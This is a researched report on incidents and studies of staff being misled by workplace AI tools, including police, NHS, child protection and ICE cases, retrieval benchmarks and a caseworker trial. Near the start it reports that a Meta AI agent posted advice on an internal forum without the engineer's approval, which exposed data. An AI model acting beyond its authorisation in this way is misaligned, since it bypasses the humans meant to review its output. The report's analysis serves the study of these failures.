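In the same month, an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question. The agent, an AI system that can take actions as well as write text, posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.

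An employee at Meta followed incorrect advice from an AI agent, which let engineers without authorisation see large amounts of company and user data. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, but nearly two according to *Incident 1471* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Meta classed the event as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

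If the agent had shown the engineer its draft before posting, he could have corrected it or decided not to post it. Instead, a reader who needed help with the question had to judge the advice. The public accounts do not explain why the advice was wrong, so a stale document is only one possible cause.

Meta confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". That could be true even though the data was exposed, because employees who had access to it may not have opened it. Harm to users is therefore unproven. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, told ITPro that the agent could cause a breach without privileged access because a human trusted its output.

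A Meta spokesperson also told The Guardian that a human could have given bad advice too. That is reasonable, since colleagues do give each other bad technical advice, but whether it excuses the tool depends on how often humans and the tool are wrong and how many questions each answers. Suppose a helpful engineer answers five questions a week and an agent answers 500, and both are wrong 2% of the time. The engineer would post one wrong answer every ten weeks, and the agent would post ten every week. The agent would also post 490 correct answers a week, so a company might still want it, but reviewers would have far more mistakes to catch.

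### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the stadium. The local safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others discuss the safety of public events, had advised Aston Villa not to sell tickets to away supporters. The decision led to international criticism and several inquiries.

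West Midlands Police gave the safety advisory group a document stating that Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had not played each other. According to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI to prepare the document. Another interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

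Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote this account as an interim letter to the home secretary. His team had interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of the group's meetings. The letter makes it possible to put the main events in order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | West Midlands Police hold a video meeting with Dutch commanders about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. Nobody records it. |
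| 7 October | A police commander briefs the safety group orally, without material inaccuracies. |
| 10 October | A more senior commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. |
| 16 October | Police brief the group again, without repeating those inaccuracies. The group advises Aston Villa to give away fans no tickets. |
| 24 October | Police give the group a written report that includes the false match. |
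| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans. |
| 23 November | The Sunday Times questions the accuracy of the police's information. |

The group barred the fans eight days before it received the report in which Cooke identified the false match, so the ban can't be attributed simply to a hallucination. The report may still have helped keep the ban in place, because the group's chair had promised to use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". In *2026 Statement on the Chair of West Midlands Police*, the home secretary, Mahmood (2026), called the meeting on 24 October "crucial". Cooke also thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they first recommended the ban.

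The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, said the briefing of 24 October had "underpinned" the decision. That conflicts with Cooke's timeline unless the IOPC meant the decision to keep the ban.

The false match was probably a small part of the case for the ban. The sentence Cooke quoted gives the match's date and competition but mentions no disorder. The police were also worried about protests, and their report contained other errors that did concern violence. It put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. According to the police report, Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river", but the only such incident Dutch police described was of a Maccabi supporter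 who ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of pro-Palestinian demonstrators.

Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. He did not attribute these errors to AI. Confirmation bias, rather than any particular faith in Copilot, might also explain why the false match survived.

In February 2026, however, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee concluded that Copilot was responsible for more than the match. Harris (2026) reported in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the MPs had seen confidential evidence about the origin of some of the force's key claims. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the committee found that false information from AI had supported the description of the fans as "high risk". If the police obtained such claims before 16 October, the tool influenced the original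 decision more than Cooke's letter suggests. The press accounts do not date the searches, and outsiders cannot examine the confidential evidence.

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure to validate information, which might have caught the error, and it had assigned a commander to handle intelligence for the match. But some of the material in the written report never went through that structure, and the intelligence commander had no part in preparing the report. A different commander wrote it, and the most senior level of the force approved it, but that later approval didn't replace the skipped validation. Anyone who had looked up Maccabi's past fixtures could have found the mistake. According to LBC's account of the committee's findings, the force "failed to carry out 'even basic due diligence'".

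Guildford stepped down in January 2026, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

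The inspectorate published its final report in September. It recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment prepared with AI, and that members of safety groups declare when they have used AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). By then, West Midlands Police had stopped using AI for similar intelligence work. Other forces are likely to make more use of the same assistant, Copilot, which is available to police forces across England and Wales under a national agreement. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced an online course on it less than two weeks before the inspectorate's report.

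### A diagnosis the reviewer had noticed was wrong

In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London received an invitation to an annual eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, an article for the magazine Fortune, Nolan (2025) reviewed his records from a National Health Service (NHS) general practice and traced the mistake to them.

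The practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that reads incoming documents and drafts summaries for staff to approve. Around the time the patient went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, a summary labelled as generated by Annie appeared in his record. It described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines and doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. The letter it summarised had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". This looks like the placeholder text that developers use in demonstrations, but Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions, so how it got into a patient's file remains unexplained.

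Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said the employee responsible for checking the summary had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS worker told Fortune that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

If Noble's account is right, this was not automation bias, because the employee did not believe the tool. The wrong record was still filed, but a test that only measured whether reviewers noticed the error would have counted this case as a success. To detect the failure, an evaluator would have to check the record after the reviewer had finished. The software could also make this slip less likely, for example by holding a draft that a reviewer has started to correct until they confirm which version to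 keep.

The screening invitation presumably followed from the false diagnosis, although Nolan did not establish every step between them. The patient worried briefly, then assumed the invitation was an administrative mistake. By chance he had a blood test the next day, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through the record with him. He could easily have missed the cause without that appointment. The known harm is small, but a false record of heart disease and several medicines could mislead a doctor in an emergency.

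### A child's doll in a court report

In the oldest and best-documented case, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing in the Australian state of Victoria told the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), in December 2023 that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The court needed the report to decide whether a young child, whose parents had been charged in relation to sexual offences, required protection.

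OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the worker's report contained inaccurate personal information that downplayed the danger to the child. The child's father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes. The worker's report listed the doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they provided "age-appropriate toys".

The doll was real, but the text reversed its significance, so this was not a hallucination in the same sense as the football match. A checker who only confirmed that each object in the report appeared in the case file would have missed the error. Catching it required knowing why the doll was in the file.

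The worker submitted the report to the court. About a week later, before a further hearing, a legal officer reviewed it and recognised signs that a language model had written parts of it. OVIC concluded that the errors did not change the decisions of the child protection service or the court. But it found a serious breach of privacy rules, partly because the worker had entered names and details of the family into ChatGPT and so disclosed them to OpenAI, the company that runs it. That disclosure would have been a breach even if the answer had been entirely correct.

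ChatGPT is a public tool, but the court, the child and the parents were in the same position as people affected by an internal one, because they received a professional's report without being told how the professional had written it. The version used, from 2023, was much weaker than current models, so the case is poor evidence of how often such a misreading would happen now.

The department accepted that it had breached the rules, but said the regulator, OVIC, had not found that any staff used generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had made that finding on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard of proof in civil cases. It ordered the department to block child protection staff from 15 named AI tools until November 2026 and to report four times on whether the measures were working. The department had already issued guidance on generative AI, but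 OVIC thought guidance alone was too weak for work in which a wrong opinion could do lasting harm to a child.

### Recruits on the wrong course

A borderline case involves an AI tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. NBC News reported in January 2026 that the tool had sorted recruits into the wrong training. Recruits with police experience could take a four-week online course, while others were supposed to attend an eight-week academy. The tool apparently classified recruits as having police experience if the word "officer" appeared on their CV, even in a title such as "compliance officer".

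The tool sorted employees and gave them no guidance on how to treat the public. Any harm would come later, if a recruit who had missed lessons on immigration law or firearms made a mistake that those lessons would have prevented. In that respect the case resembles that of a faulty training assistant.

There is less evidence for this case than for the others. NBC's sources were two unnamed officials who could not say how many recruits had missed the longer course. They said ICE had found the error in autumn 2025 and begun checking CVs by hand. They also said the recruits had probably received further training at their field offices. NBC did not link the missing training to any particular wrongful arrest or injury.

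### How often this happens

Published cases do not show how often employees cause harm by acting on wrong answers from internal AI tools. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many answers the tools gave, how many were wrong, how many of the wrong answers staff acted on, and how many people were affected. Amazon and Meta each described a single event and gave none of these totals.

The number of published cases is also a poor guide to the number of unpublished ones. Suppose one in ten wrong answers that reach a client leads to a complaint, one in ten complaints leads somebody to examine the tool, and one in ten examinations becomes public. Each published case then represents 1,000 wrong answers that reached clients. If the fraction at each step is one half, each published case represents only eight. Nobody has measured these fractions, and they surely differ between a hospital and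 a shop.

Victoria provides a rare example of what a search can add to incident reports. After the court report came to light, the department reviewed a year of cases handled by the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT to draft documents. Those signs do not prove that staff used it or that the documents were wrong, but the department had not known about any of these cases before one error prompted the review. Its records also showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. OVIC found that the department had almost no way to know what they had typed or what they had done with the replies.

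Public databases collect cases but cannot supply the missing totals. The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta is based on one article from The Verge, which credits The Information, so the three publications together provide one original account and a comment from the company. The entry's automatically generated list of similar incidents contains three, all about self-driving cars, so it is little help in finding other cases of employees misled by internal tools.

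The cases that do surface are also unusual. A non-existent football match is easy to disprove, and "Health City" is obviously invented. The Maccabi report was leaked to the press during an international controversy, so it received scrutiny that many ordinary police documents never get. Amazon and Meta had engineers who routinely investigate outages and security alerts. A benefits adviser's plausible but wrong answer about gift income has none of these features. Published incidents therefore probably make the typical error seem stranger than it is, and may also make it seem easier to spot.

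### What staff would have done without the tool

An incident report describes what happened with the tool, but measuring the harm the tool did also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which varies by case. A clerk summarising a letter about tonsillitis by hand might have left something out, but would be very unlikely to invent a hospital and a list of medicines. Similarly, OVIC thought that the description of the doll clearly did not come from expert human analysis. In both cases the tool almost certainly introduced the error.

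It is harder to tell whether the tool made a difference in the Amazon case. Without it, the engineer might have opened the same wiki page, failed to notice its age and made the same change, or he might have seen an old date at the top and asked a colleague. In Birmingham, the police misreported what their Dutch colleagues had told them. If the police made those errors themselves, they would probably have written a misleading report without Copilot too, though it would not have included the football match that Copilot added.

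Reports also leave out the errors that tools prevent. If an AI assistant had warned the Amazon engineer that his planned change was dangerous, there would have been no outage and no statement. An incident database wouldn't include such warnings, though it might include a single wrong answer. So the number of recorded incidents can't show whether internal tools are safe or whether they make organisations more dangerous overall.

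### Errors that nobody traced to a tool

Investigators can only report a tool's part in an error if they discover it. In Birmingham, inspectors nearly missed it because the head of the force told both them and MPs that the force had not used AI. They learned otherwise from another interviewee. Without that person's account, they could have recorded the false match as just another mistake in a careless document.

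The London patient was lucky that the false summary carried the name of the tool, because many AI-written notes look like any others once a member of staff has approved them. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes errors a health watchdog collected from software that listens to consultations and drafts notes. One note replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The watchdog warned that such mistakes may remain in the record if the patient does not catch them.

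Patients, like the benefits client, are poorly placed to do this. The NHS worker who spoke to Fortune thought many elderly or less literate patients might not know anything was wrong. If one of them were later harmed, the record would show that a doctor had approved the note, and an investigator who found the wrong drug in it might reasonably conclude that the doctor had made the mistake.

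## Bench tests of how often retrieval assistants are wrong

A bench test can measure a tool's error rate, which incident reports cannot. The tester asks the tool a fixed set of questions, with no staff or clients involved, and compares its replies with known correct answers. Real company files are confidential, so most published tests use public or invented documents. Their results are therefore a better guide to which questions cause errors than to how often a particular charity's tool is wrong.

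### Seven ways an answer goes wrong

Sometimes the right document is missing. *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test from the language model evaluation company Vals AI, includes a conversation about how long leftover SNAP money stays on the card of someone in Missouri who no longer qualifies. Federal rules let states count this period by either of two methods. The model could not find which method Missouri uses because the state's policy memos are behind a password. Its response included this limitation and a suggestion to plan for the stricter method. A caseworker's tool might have those memos, but it would still lack any rule that exists only in a manager's email.

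The search can also fetch an outdated document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, applied the "undue burden" test to abortion restrictions, although the US Supreme Court had overruled that test in 2022. Current documents can also conflict with each other. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) found in *Policy Central* that one rule in a police department's library required two hours of refresher training a year and another required four. A tool that retrieves only one of these rules will state it without qualification.

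If the software splits a SNAP manual so that the rule to count all income is in one passage and the exemption for small, irregular gifts is in the next, the search may return only the first.

The model can misread a passage even when it has the right one. According to an answer from Westlaw's AI tool, a court had recognised players' rights in the things they made in the online game Second Life, but the court had only described an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. A citation can also fail to support the sentence it is attached to. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that legal AI tools often cite cases that do not support the principle claimed. Someone who only checked that the case existed would miss this error.

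Finally, a tool can answer when it should decline. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked models how much protection copper horse armour gives in the video game Minecraft, but gave them documents older than the item. One model replied that there was no such item and offered the figure for golden armour.

### Finding the right document

Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, come closest to testing an ordinary office's retrieval assistant. They used language models to write about 500,000 documents for an imaginary software company, including chat messages, emails, support tickets and wiki pages. They misfiled some documents and planted contradictory copies of others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then answered 500 questions and judged whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. It ignored differences of style but failed any answer that contradicted the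 reference on a fact or number.

The researchers compared three kinds of search. Keyword search looks for the words in the question. Vector search, which the charity's tool uses, looks for passages with a similar meaning. In the third method, a model browsed the files itself for up to ten minutes.

| Questions | Correct with keyword search | Correct with vector search | Correct with a model browsing the files |
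|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 69% | 51% | 61% |
| Roundabout wording (125) | 45% | 33% | 42% |
| Answer spread over one long document (40) | 85% | 58% | 75% |
| Conflicting documents (20) | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Answer not in the documents (20) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same model wrote every answer, so the differences come from the search. Keyword search found 68% of the documents needed, and vector search found 46%. A better model can't make up for pages the search doesn't find. Both methods also found a smaller share of them as the collection grew from 5,000 documents to half a million. A pilot with a few hundred hand-picked manuals will therefore probably look better than a tool connected to everything on the company's servers.

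Most of the authors work for Onyx, an AI software company, and they concede that the invented conversations are tidier than real ones. The perfect score in the last row is based on only 20 questions. A tool that wrongly answered one in ten unanswerable questions would still have about a 12% chance of making no mistakes on all 20.

### Conflicts that a search misses

The 90% figure for conflicting documents may be too high. The planted contradictions were near-copies with a few facts changed, so a search that found one would tend to find the other. Real rules can conflict without looking alike. In the police library, one rule forbids narcotics officers from wearing uniforms off duty, and another requires uniforms on extra-duty jobs. When Baker and colleagues searched for text similar to either rule, the other was not among the 20 closest of nearly 20,000 sections.

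One system was tested on 26 pairs of conflicting policy passages. It recognised 23 of the conflicts when given both passages, but only 16 (62%) when it had to find the pair itself. Plain similarity search placed the conflicting section in its top ten results only 57% of the time. The organisation that ran the test also develops the software, and language models did most of the labelling, with people checking disputed cases. The test searched with policy sections rather than advisers' questions, so these percentages do not carry over directly to advisers' use. Still, a tool that retrieves only one of two conflicting rules cannot warn anyone about the other. Organisations mostly look for such contradictions by hand, according to *CLASH* (2026).

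### Knowing when to decline

Thakur and colleagues tested refusals on a larger scale. They gave 27 language models access to Minecraft wiki pages from March 2025 and asked 300 questions about features that the wiki described only later. The correct response was that the answer was not available. Another model classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 96% of a sample.

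Without any documents, the models correctly declined to answer 17% of the time on average. A single search raised this rate to 56%. When the models could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46%, while accuracy on 700 answerable questions barely changed. In one case, a model correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. A benefits tool could similarly confuse gifts with charitable donations. *SoK* (2026) describes a related risk of repeated searching, in which an unsupported statement from one round is used as material for the next.

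Larger models answered more questions accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correctly declining to answer. Special training helped with this. One small model trained to decline did so on 89% of the unanswerable questions, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones.

These results look much worse than the perfect score on company documents. One reason may be that Sun's team used a single strong model, whereas 20 of the 27 models here were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Thakur's team also counted it as a failure when a model denied that something existed merely because its documents did not mention it. That rule is sensible for benefits work. If a deduction started last month, a reply that it doesn't exist could cost a client money, while "I can't find it" would lead the adviser to ask a colleague.

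### Legal research tools since 2024

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools that lawyers were already using and graded the answers by hand. The vendors had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. This broad definition includes relying on overruled law and misreading cases. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

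Those products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a later test of 210 legal research questions, in which four AI tools, including ChatGPT, were accurate 79% to 81% of the time, compared with 71% for lawyers researching by hand. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which make the three products in the 2024 study, did not take part.

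*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluated eight combinations of search method and model on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On data protection, GPT-5 made such a claim in 20% of its answers with keyword search and 36% with vector search. The 8% figure, for GPT-5 on the civil code, may be too low, because the paper reports 17% for the same system when it counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, and those should all count as unsupported too.

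These figures do not form a trend. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI measure different tasks, each at a single moment. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

### Food benefits

Vals AI's benchmark is the closest in subject to the cash-gift case. It contains 459 SNAP scenarios from all 50 states and two territories, and the published scores use a random 230 of them. One language model plays the client. The model under test talks to the client and searches the web, and a third model grades the conversation against a checklist of about seven points that SNAP experts validated. In October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, met 77% of the points. The best score in the original June study was 68%.

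A reply can lose a point by leaving something out, so this does not mean that 23% of Claude's replies were false. On a sample of 124 points, the grading model agreed with the experts 81% of the time. It failed 15 points that they had passed and passed 7 that they had failed, so the published scores may be slightly low. The models also had access only to the public web, while a caseworker's tool would have trusted official documents. Vals AI leaves testing the models with such documents to future research.

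### Why one accuracy figure misleads

If a vendor reports that its tool is 80% accurate, an office that assumes a one-in-five risk of error on every question will trust the tool too much on some topics and too little on others. In Vals AI's June study, 12 models averaged 66% on student eligibility but 55% on income, the topic the cash gift falls under. The highest- and lowest-scoring topics averaged 86% and 41%, but they had only two or three questions each. Strong and weak models struggled with much the same stages of the benefits process, so a second tool may be a poor check on the first.

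A rule change can make a whole class of answers wrong overnight. For example, a tool might be right 95% of the time on every topic, in an office where one question in ten depends on SNAP's income limits. If the limits change on 1 October and nobody updates the index until 1 November, every October answer that depends on them is wrong. Accuracy falls to about 86% for October but is still 94% for the whole year.

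Real tests show some of this pattern. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that in 2024 experiments with older chatbots, answers were least current when the question gave an income to compare with the limit. Vals AI found that models scored lower on recent changes to immigrants' eligibility, but not on new exceptions to the work requirements. It suspects that the models had learned about the exceptions from wide public discussion, which an organisation's internal rules don't get.

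Error rates also depend on whether a test counts claims or whole answers. In Das and colleagues' test on data protection law, only 1.5% of the claims in GPT-5's answers were unsupported when it used keyword search. But the average answer made 18 claims, and 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A vendor could honestly advertise the 1.5% figure, even though the 20% figure is the relevant one for an adviser who relies on whole answers.

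Refusals and wrong answers also lower accuracy equally. Suppose one tool answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, while another answers 70 correctly and 5 wrongly and declines 25. The first is more accurate but gives four times as many wrong answers. An adviser who gets a refusal knows he has to look elsewhere, but one who gets a fluent wrong answer has no reason to. The second tool is therefore safer if staff have another source and the time to use it.

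Counting only wrong answers can make a tool look more reliable than it is. In the 2024 legal study, Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were refusals or lacked proper sources, and nearly half of the rest were hallucinations.

### Changing a rule and asking again

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They asked models about each case without documents, then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly with one outdated document attached. In a comparison based on about 50 questions per model, Llama then gave a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen 37%. With an added instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5,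 a stronger model, had answered 83 medical questions correctly but no longer did so for 74 of them after seeing an outdated document.

Developers often instruct retrieval assistants to rely on the documents supplied, which discourages hallucination but makes stale documents more dangerous. The effect could be stronger inside a company, because a model cannot have learned the firm's current refund policy in training and so has no correct answer to compare with an outdated document. *HoH* (2025) found outdated passages riskier than no relevant passages, because models with nothing relevant to read were more often appropriately uncertain.

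Putting a date on the page helps surprisingly little. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the model had to answer and left the old document as it was, which had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. People who maintain a manual should therefore write an end date, such as "valid until 30 September 2026", on any old page that has to stay in the index. Ranking newer documents higher in the search reduced errors by 5 to 10 percentage points, but it could make results worse when the dates were wrong.

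An organisation can run a similar test on a copy of its own knowledge base. The evaluator asks about a rule, changes the rule in the documents and asks again. An invented value works best, such as an income limit of $2,317, because the model cannot have seen it in training. Different changes expose different faults:

| Change to the copy | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Replace the old page with the new one | The new limit |
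| Add the new page but leave the old one | The new limit |
| Keep both, and ask about a month before the change | The old limit |
| Add a recent staff message with a wrong figure | The new limit |
| Remove every page that gives a limit | A refusal |

The misleading message identifies tools that simply use whatever is newest. The idea comes from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which describes a test with 60 invented workplace policies in four versions each, some of them contradicted by a recent chat message. The evaluator should word each question in several ways and repeat a few questions about unchanged rules in case the edit changed those answers. Timing how long the live tool takes to reflect an edit is also useful, since clients will hear the old rule until it does.

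### AI text that comes back as a source

A tool's own answers can also add errors to its knowledge base. An adviser might paste a helpful reply into the office wiki, where the tool later finds it and offers it to a colleague as a source. Errors spread in much the same way when doctors copy notes.

Experiments, mainly with web content, have shown that AI-written text can crowd out other sources. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) gradually added AI-written articles to the web pages a search engine had returned for 1,000 questions. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, at around 68% to 70%. The AI articles drew on several of the original pages and were correct more often than those pages, so AI-written text is not necessarily worse. But an organisation that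 monitored only accuracy would not notice that its sources had changed.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) fed models articles based on the models' own earlier answers. In 80% of 1,528 simulations, the answers converged until they were essentially the same every time, and a single such article could start the process. Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, asked questions such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. They left out factual questions with one correct answer, so their result does not show that a model will converge on a wrong refund rule.

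Some systems deliberately save their answers. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) describes one that first checks whether its sources support an answer and whether the answer adds anything new. It saved 140 documents, while a version without these checks saved 500. An answer that accurately reflected an outdated page could still pass. There is good evidence that search tools retrieve AI-written text, but none of these three experiments used an organisation's internal files, so there is very little evidence on how often such text misleads staff. A simple precaution is to label AI-written text and keep it out of the index until someone has compared it with the original rule.

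### The employee's part

In all these tests, the tool's answer goes straight to a grader. At work, an employee writes the question and decides what to do with the reply.

Models' scores depend heavily on how they receive the question. In Vals AI's June study, models that received a single message and could not search the web met 28% of the checklist on average. Web search alone raised the score only to 33%, while models that could ask the client follow-up questions met 53%. An adviser may therefore get a worse answer than a benchmark would suggest if they forget to mention that the brother sends money every month, or a better one if they know which details matter.

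Employees also differ in how thoroughly they check the tool's answers. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a US federal court examined documents whose author had relied on Westlaw's AI for points of law and admitted not checking them. Suppose two offices use the same tool, which gives wrong answers to 20 questions in 100. If staff catch 15 of the errors in one office and only 2 in the other, 5 clients are misinformed in the first and 18 in the second, even though the tool's bench score is the same.

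## Experiments in which staff were shown wrong answers

In a seeded-error trial, researchers place known wrong answers among a tool's outputs and record how many of them staff accept. Such a trial can show how many of the tool's mistakes get past employees, which a bench test of the tool alone cannot. It is most informative when another group of staff answers the same questions without the tool. Researchers can then use that group's score, the unaided accuracy, to tell whether a wrong answer misled people or merely failed to help them.

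### 125 caseworkers and a simulated chatbot

Gosciak and colleagues ran the trial closest to the cash-gift case. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits and had about four years' experience on average. The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors had found in real SNAP cases, and at least two experts confirmed each answer. Every question had four or five options, so someone guessing would get 20% to 25% right.

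The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group that worked without AI. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside every question. The researchers had generated the chatbot's answers in advance with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. SNAP experts then helped them pick the most helpful correct answer to each question and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one.

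Each caseworker received suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy was set at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%. The results therefore describe how people respond to a tool of a given accuracy. They should still apply after the models that wrote the suggestions are replaced, although newer models may make their mistakes more persuasively.

Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right without suggestions. The average was 57% for those with a poor chatbot (53% to 73% accurate), 73% for those with a better one (80% to 93%), and 76% for those with one that was 96% to 100% accurate. Even the poor chatbots helped on average, so an organisation that looked only at overall scores would have had reason to adopt any of them.

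### What a wrong suggestion did

The averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The comparison below covers only the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than the rest, so unaided accuracy is lower on them.

| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
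| All 35 | 38% | 18.5% | 72.9% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |

In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers answered about 75% of easy questions correctly on their own, but only 30% after seeing a wrong suggestion. They describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, though the figures in the table give 60%. Wrong suggestions did less damage on hard questions because most caseworkers got those wrong anyway, and correct suggestions helped most on those questions.

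Only four easy questions could be compared, so one unusual question could have changed the result considerably. The 75% baseline is also probably somewhat too high. The researchers used the control group's answers both to sort the questions into easy, medium and hard and to calculate the unaided score, so a question that the group happened to guess well was more likely to count as easy.

However, a gap of 45 points is unlikely to be due to luck, and another comparison avoids the problem. The team chose three questions in advance to appear in every version of the test. Caseworkers got these right 58% of the time without a suggestion and 25% of the time after a wrong one.

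Four other questions had answers that depended on the client's circumstances. For example, an older client can deduct the cost of travelling to medical appointments, but a younger adult with no disability can't. Caseworkers answered these questions correctly only 7% of the time after a wrong suggestion, compared with 33% unaided. This result comes from only four questions, but it doesn't support the hope that staff who know a client will notice when a general answer doesn't fit that client.

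Carelessness does not seem to explain the errors. An attention check halfway through the test told participants to choose an answer they would not normally pick, and only 63% passed. The caseworkers who passed were misled at least as badly on easy questions, where their accuracy fell from 79% unaided to 24% after a wrong suggestion.

These percentages are not estimates of what happens at work. The researchers asked participants not to use outside sources, but 63% of them said they used Google at least once a day to answer clients' questions, and 17% said they consulted policy manuals as often. Staff who can look things up may catch more mistakes. The researchers also chose the most plausible wrong answers, and a real tool's errors may often be easier to spot. On the other hand, the correct answer was always among the options on the screen, whereas an adviser reading a chatbot's reply about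 gift income would have to think of the correct answer unaided.

### Why better chatbots helped less than they could have

Caseworkers' scores began to fall behind the chatbot's once its accuracy reached around 80%, and the gap was widest above 90%. Even those who saw only correct suggestions got just 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it mainly to a lack of trust.

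The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between the accuracy they perceived and the accuracy they had seen. They did not adjust how often they agreed with the chatbot based on its quality. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept a suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones.

A fixed habit of this kind would be enough to produce the plateau. Across the whole test, caseworkers were right about 79% of the time after a right suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. If those two rates applied at every level of chatbot accuracy, the average scores would be 56% with poor chatbots, 71% with better ones and 77% with near-perfect ones. The actual scores were 57%, 73% and 76%. Staff could therefore have rejected or misread about a fifth of the chatbot's correct suggestions however accurate it was, without becoming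 more suspicious as it improved.

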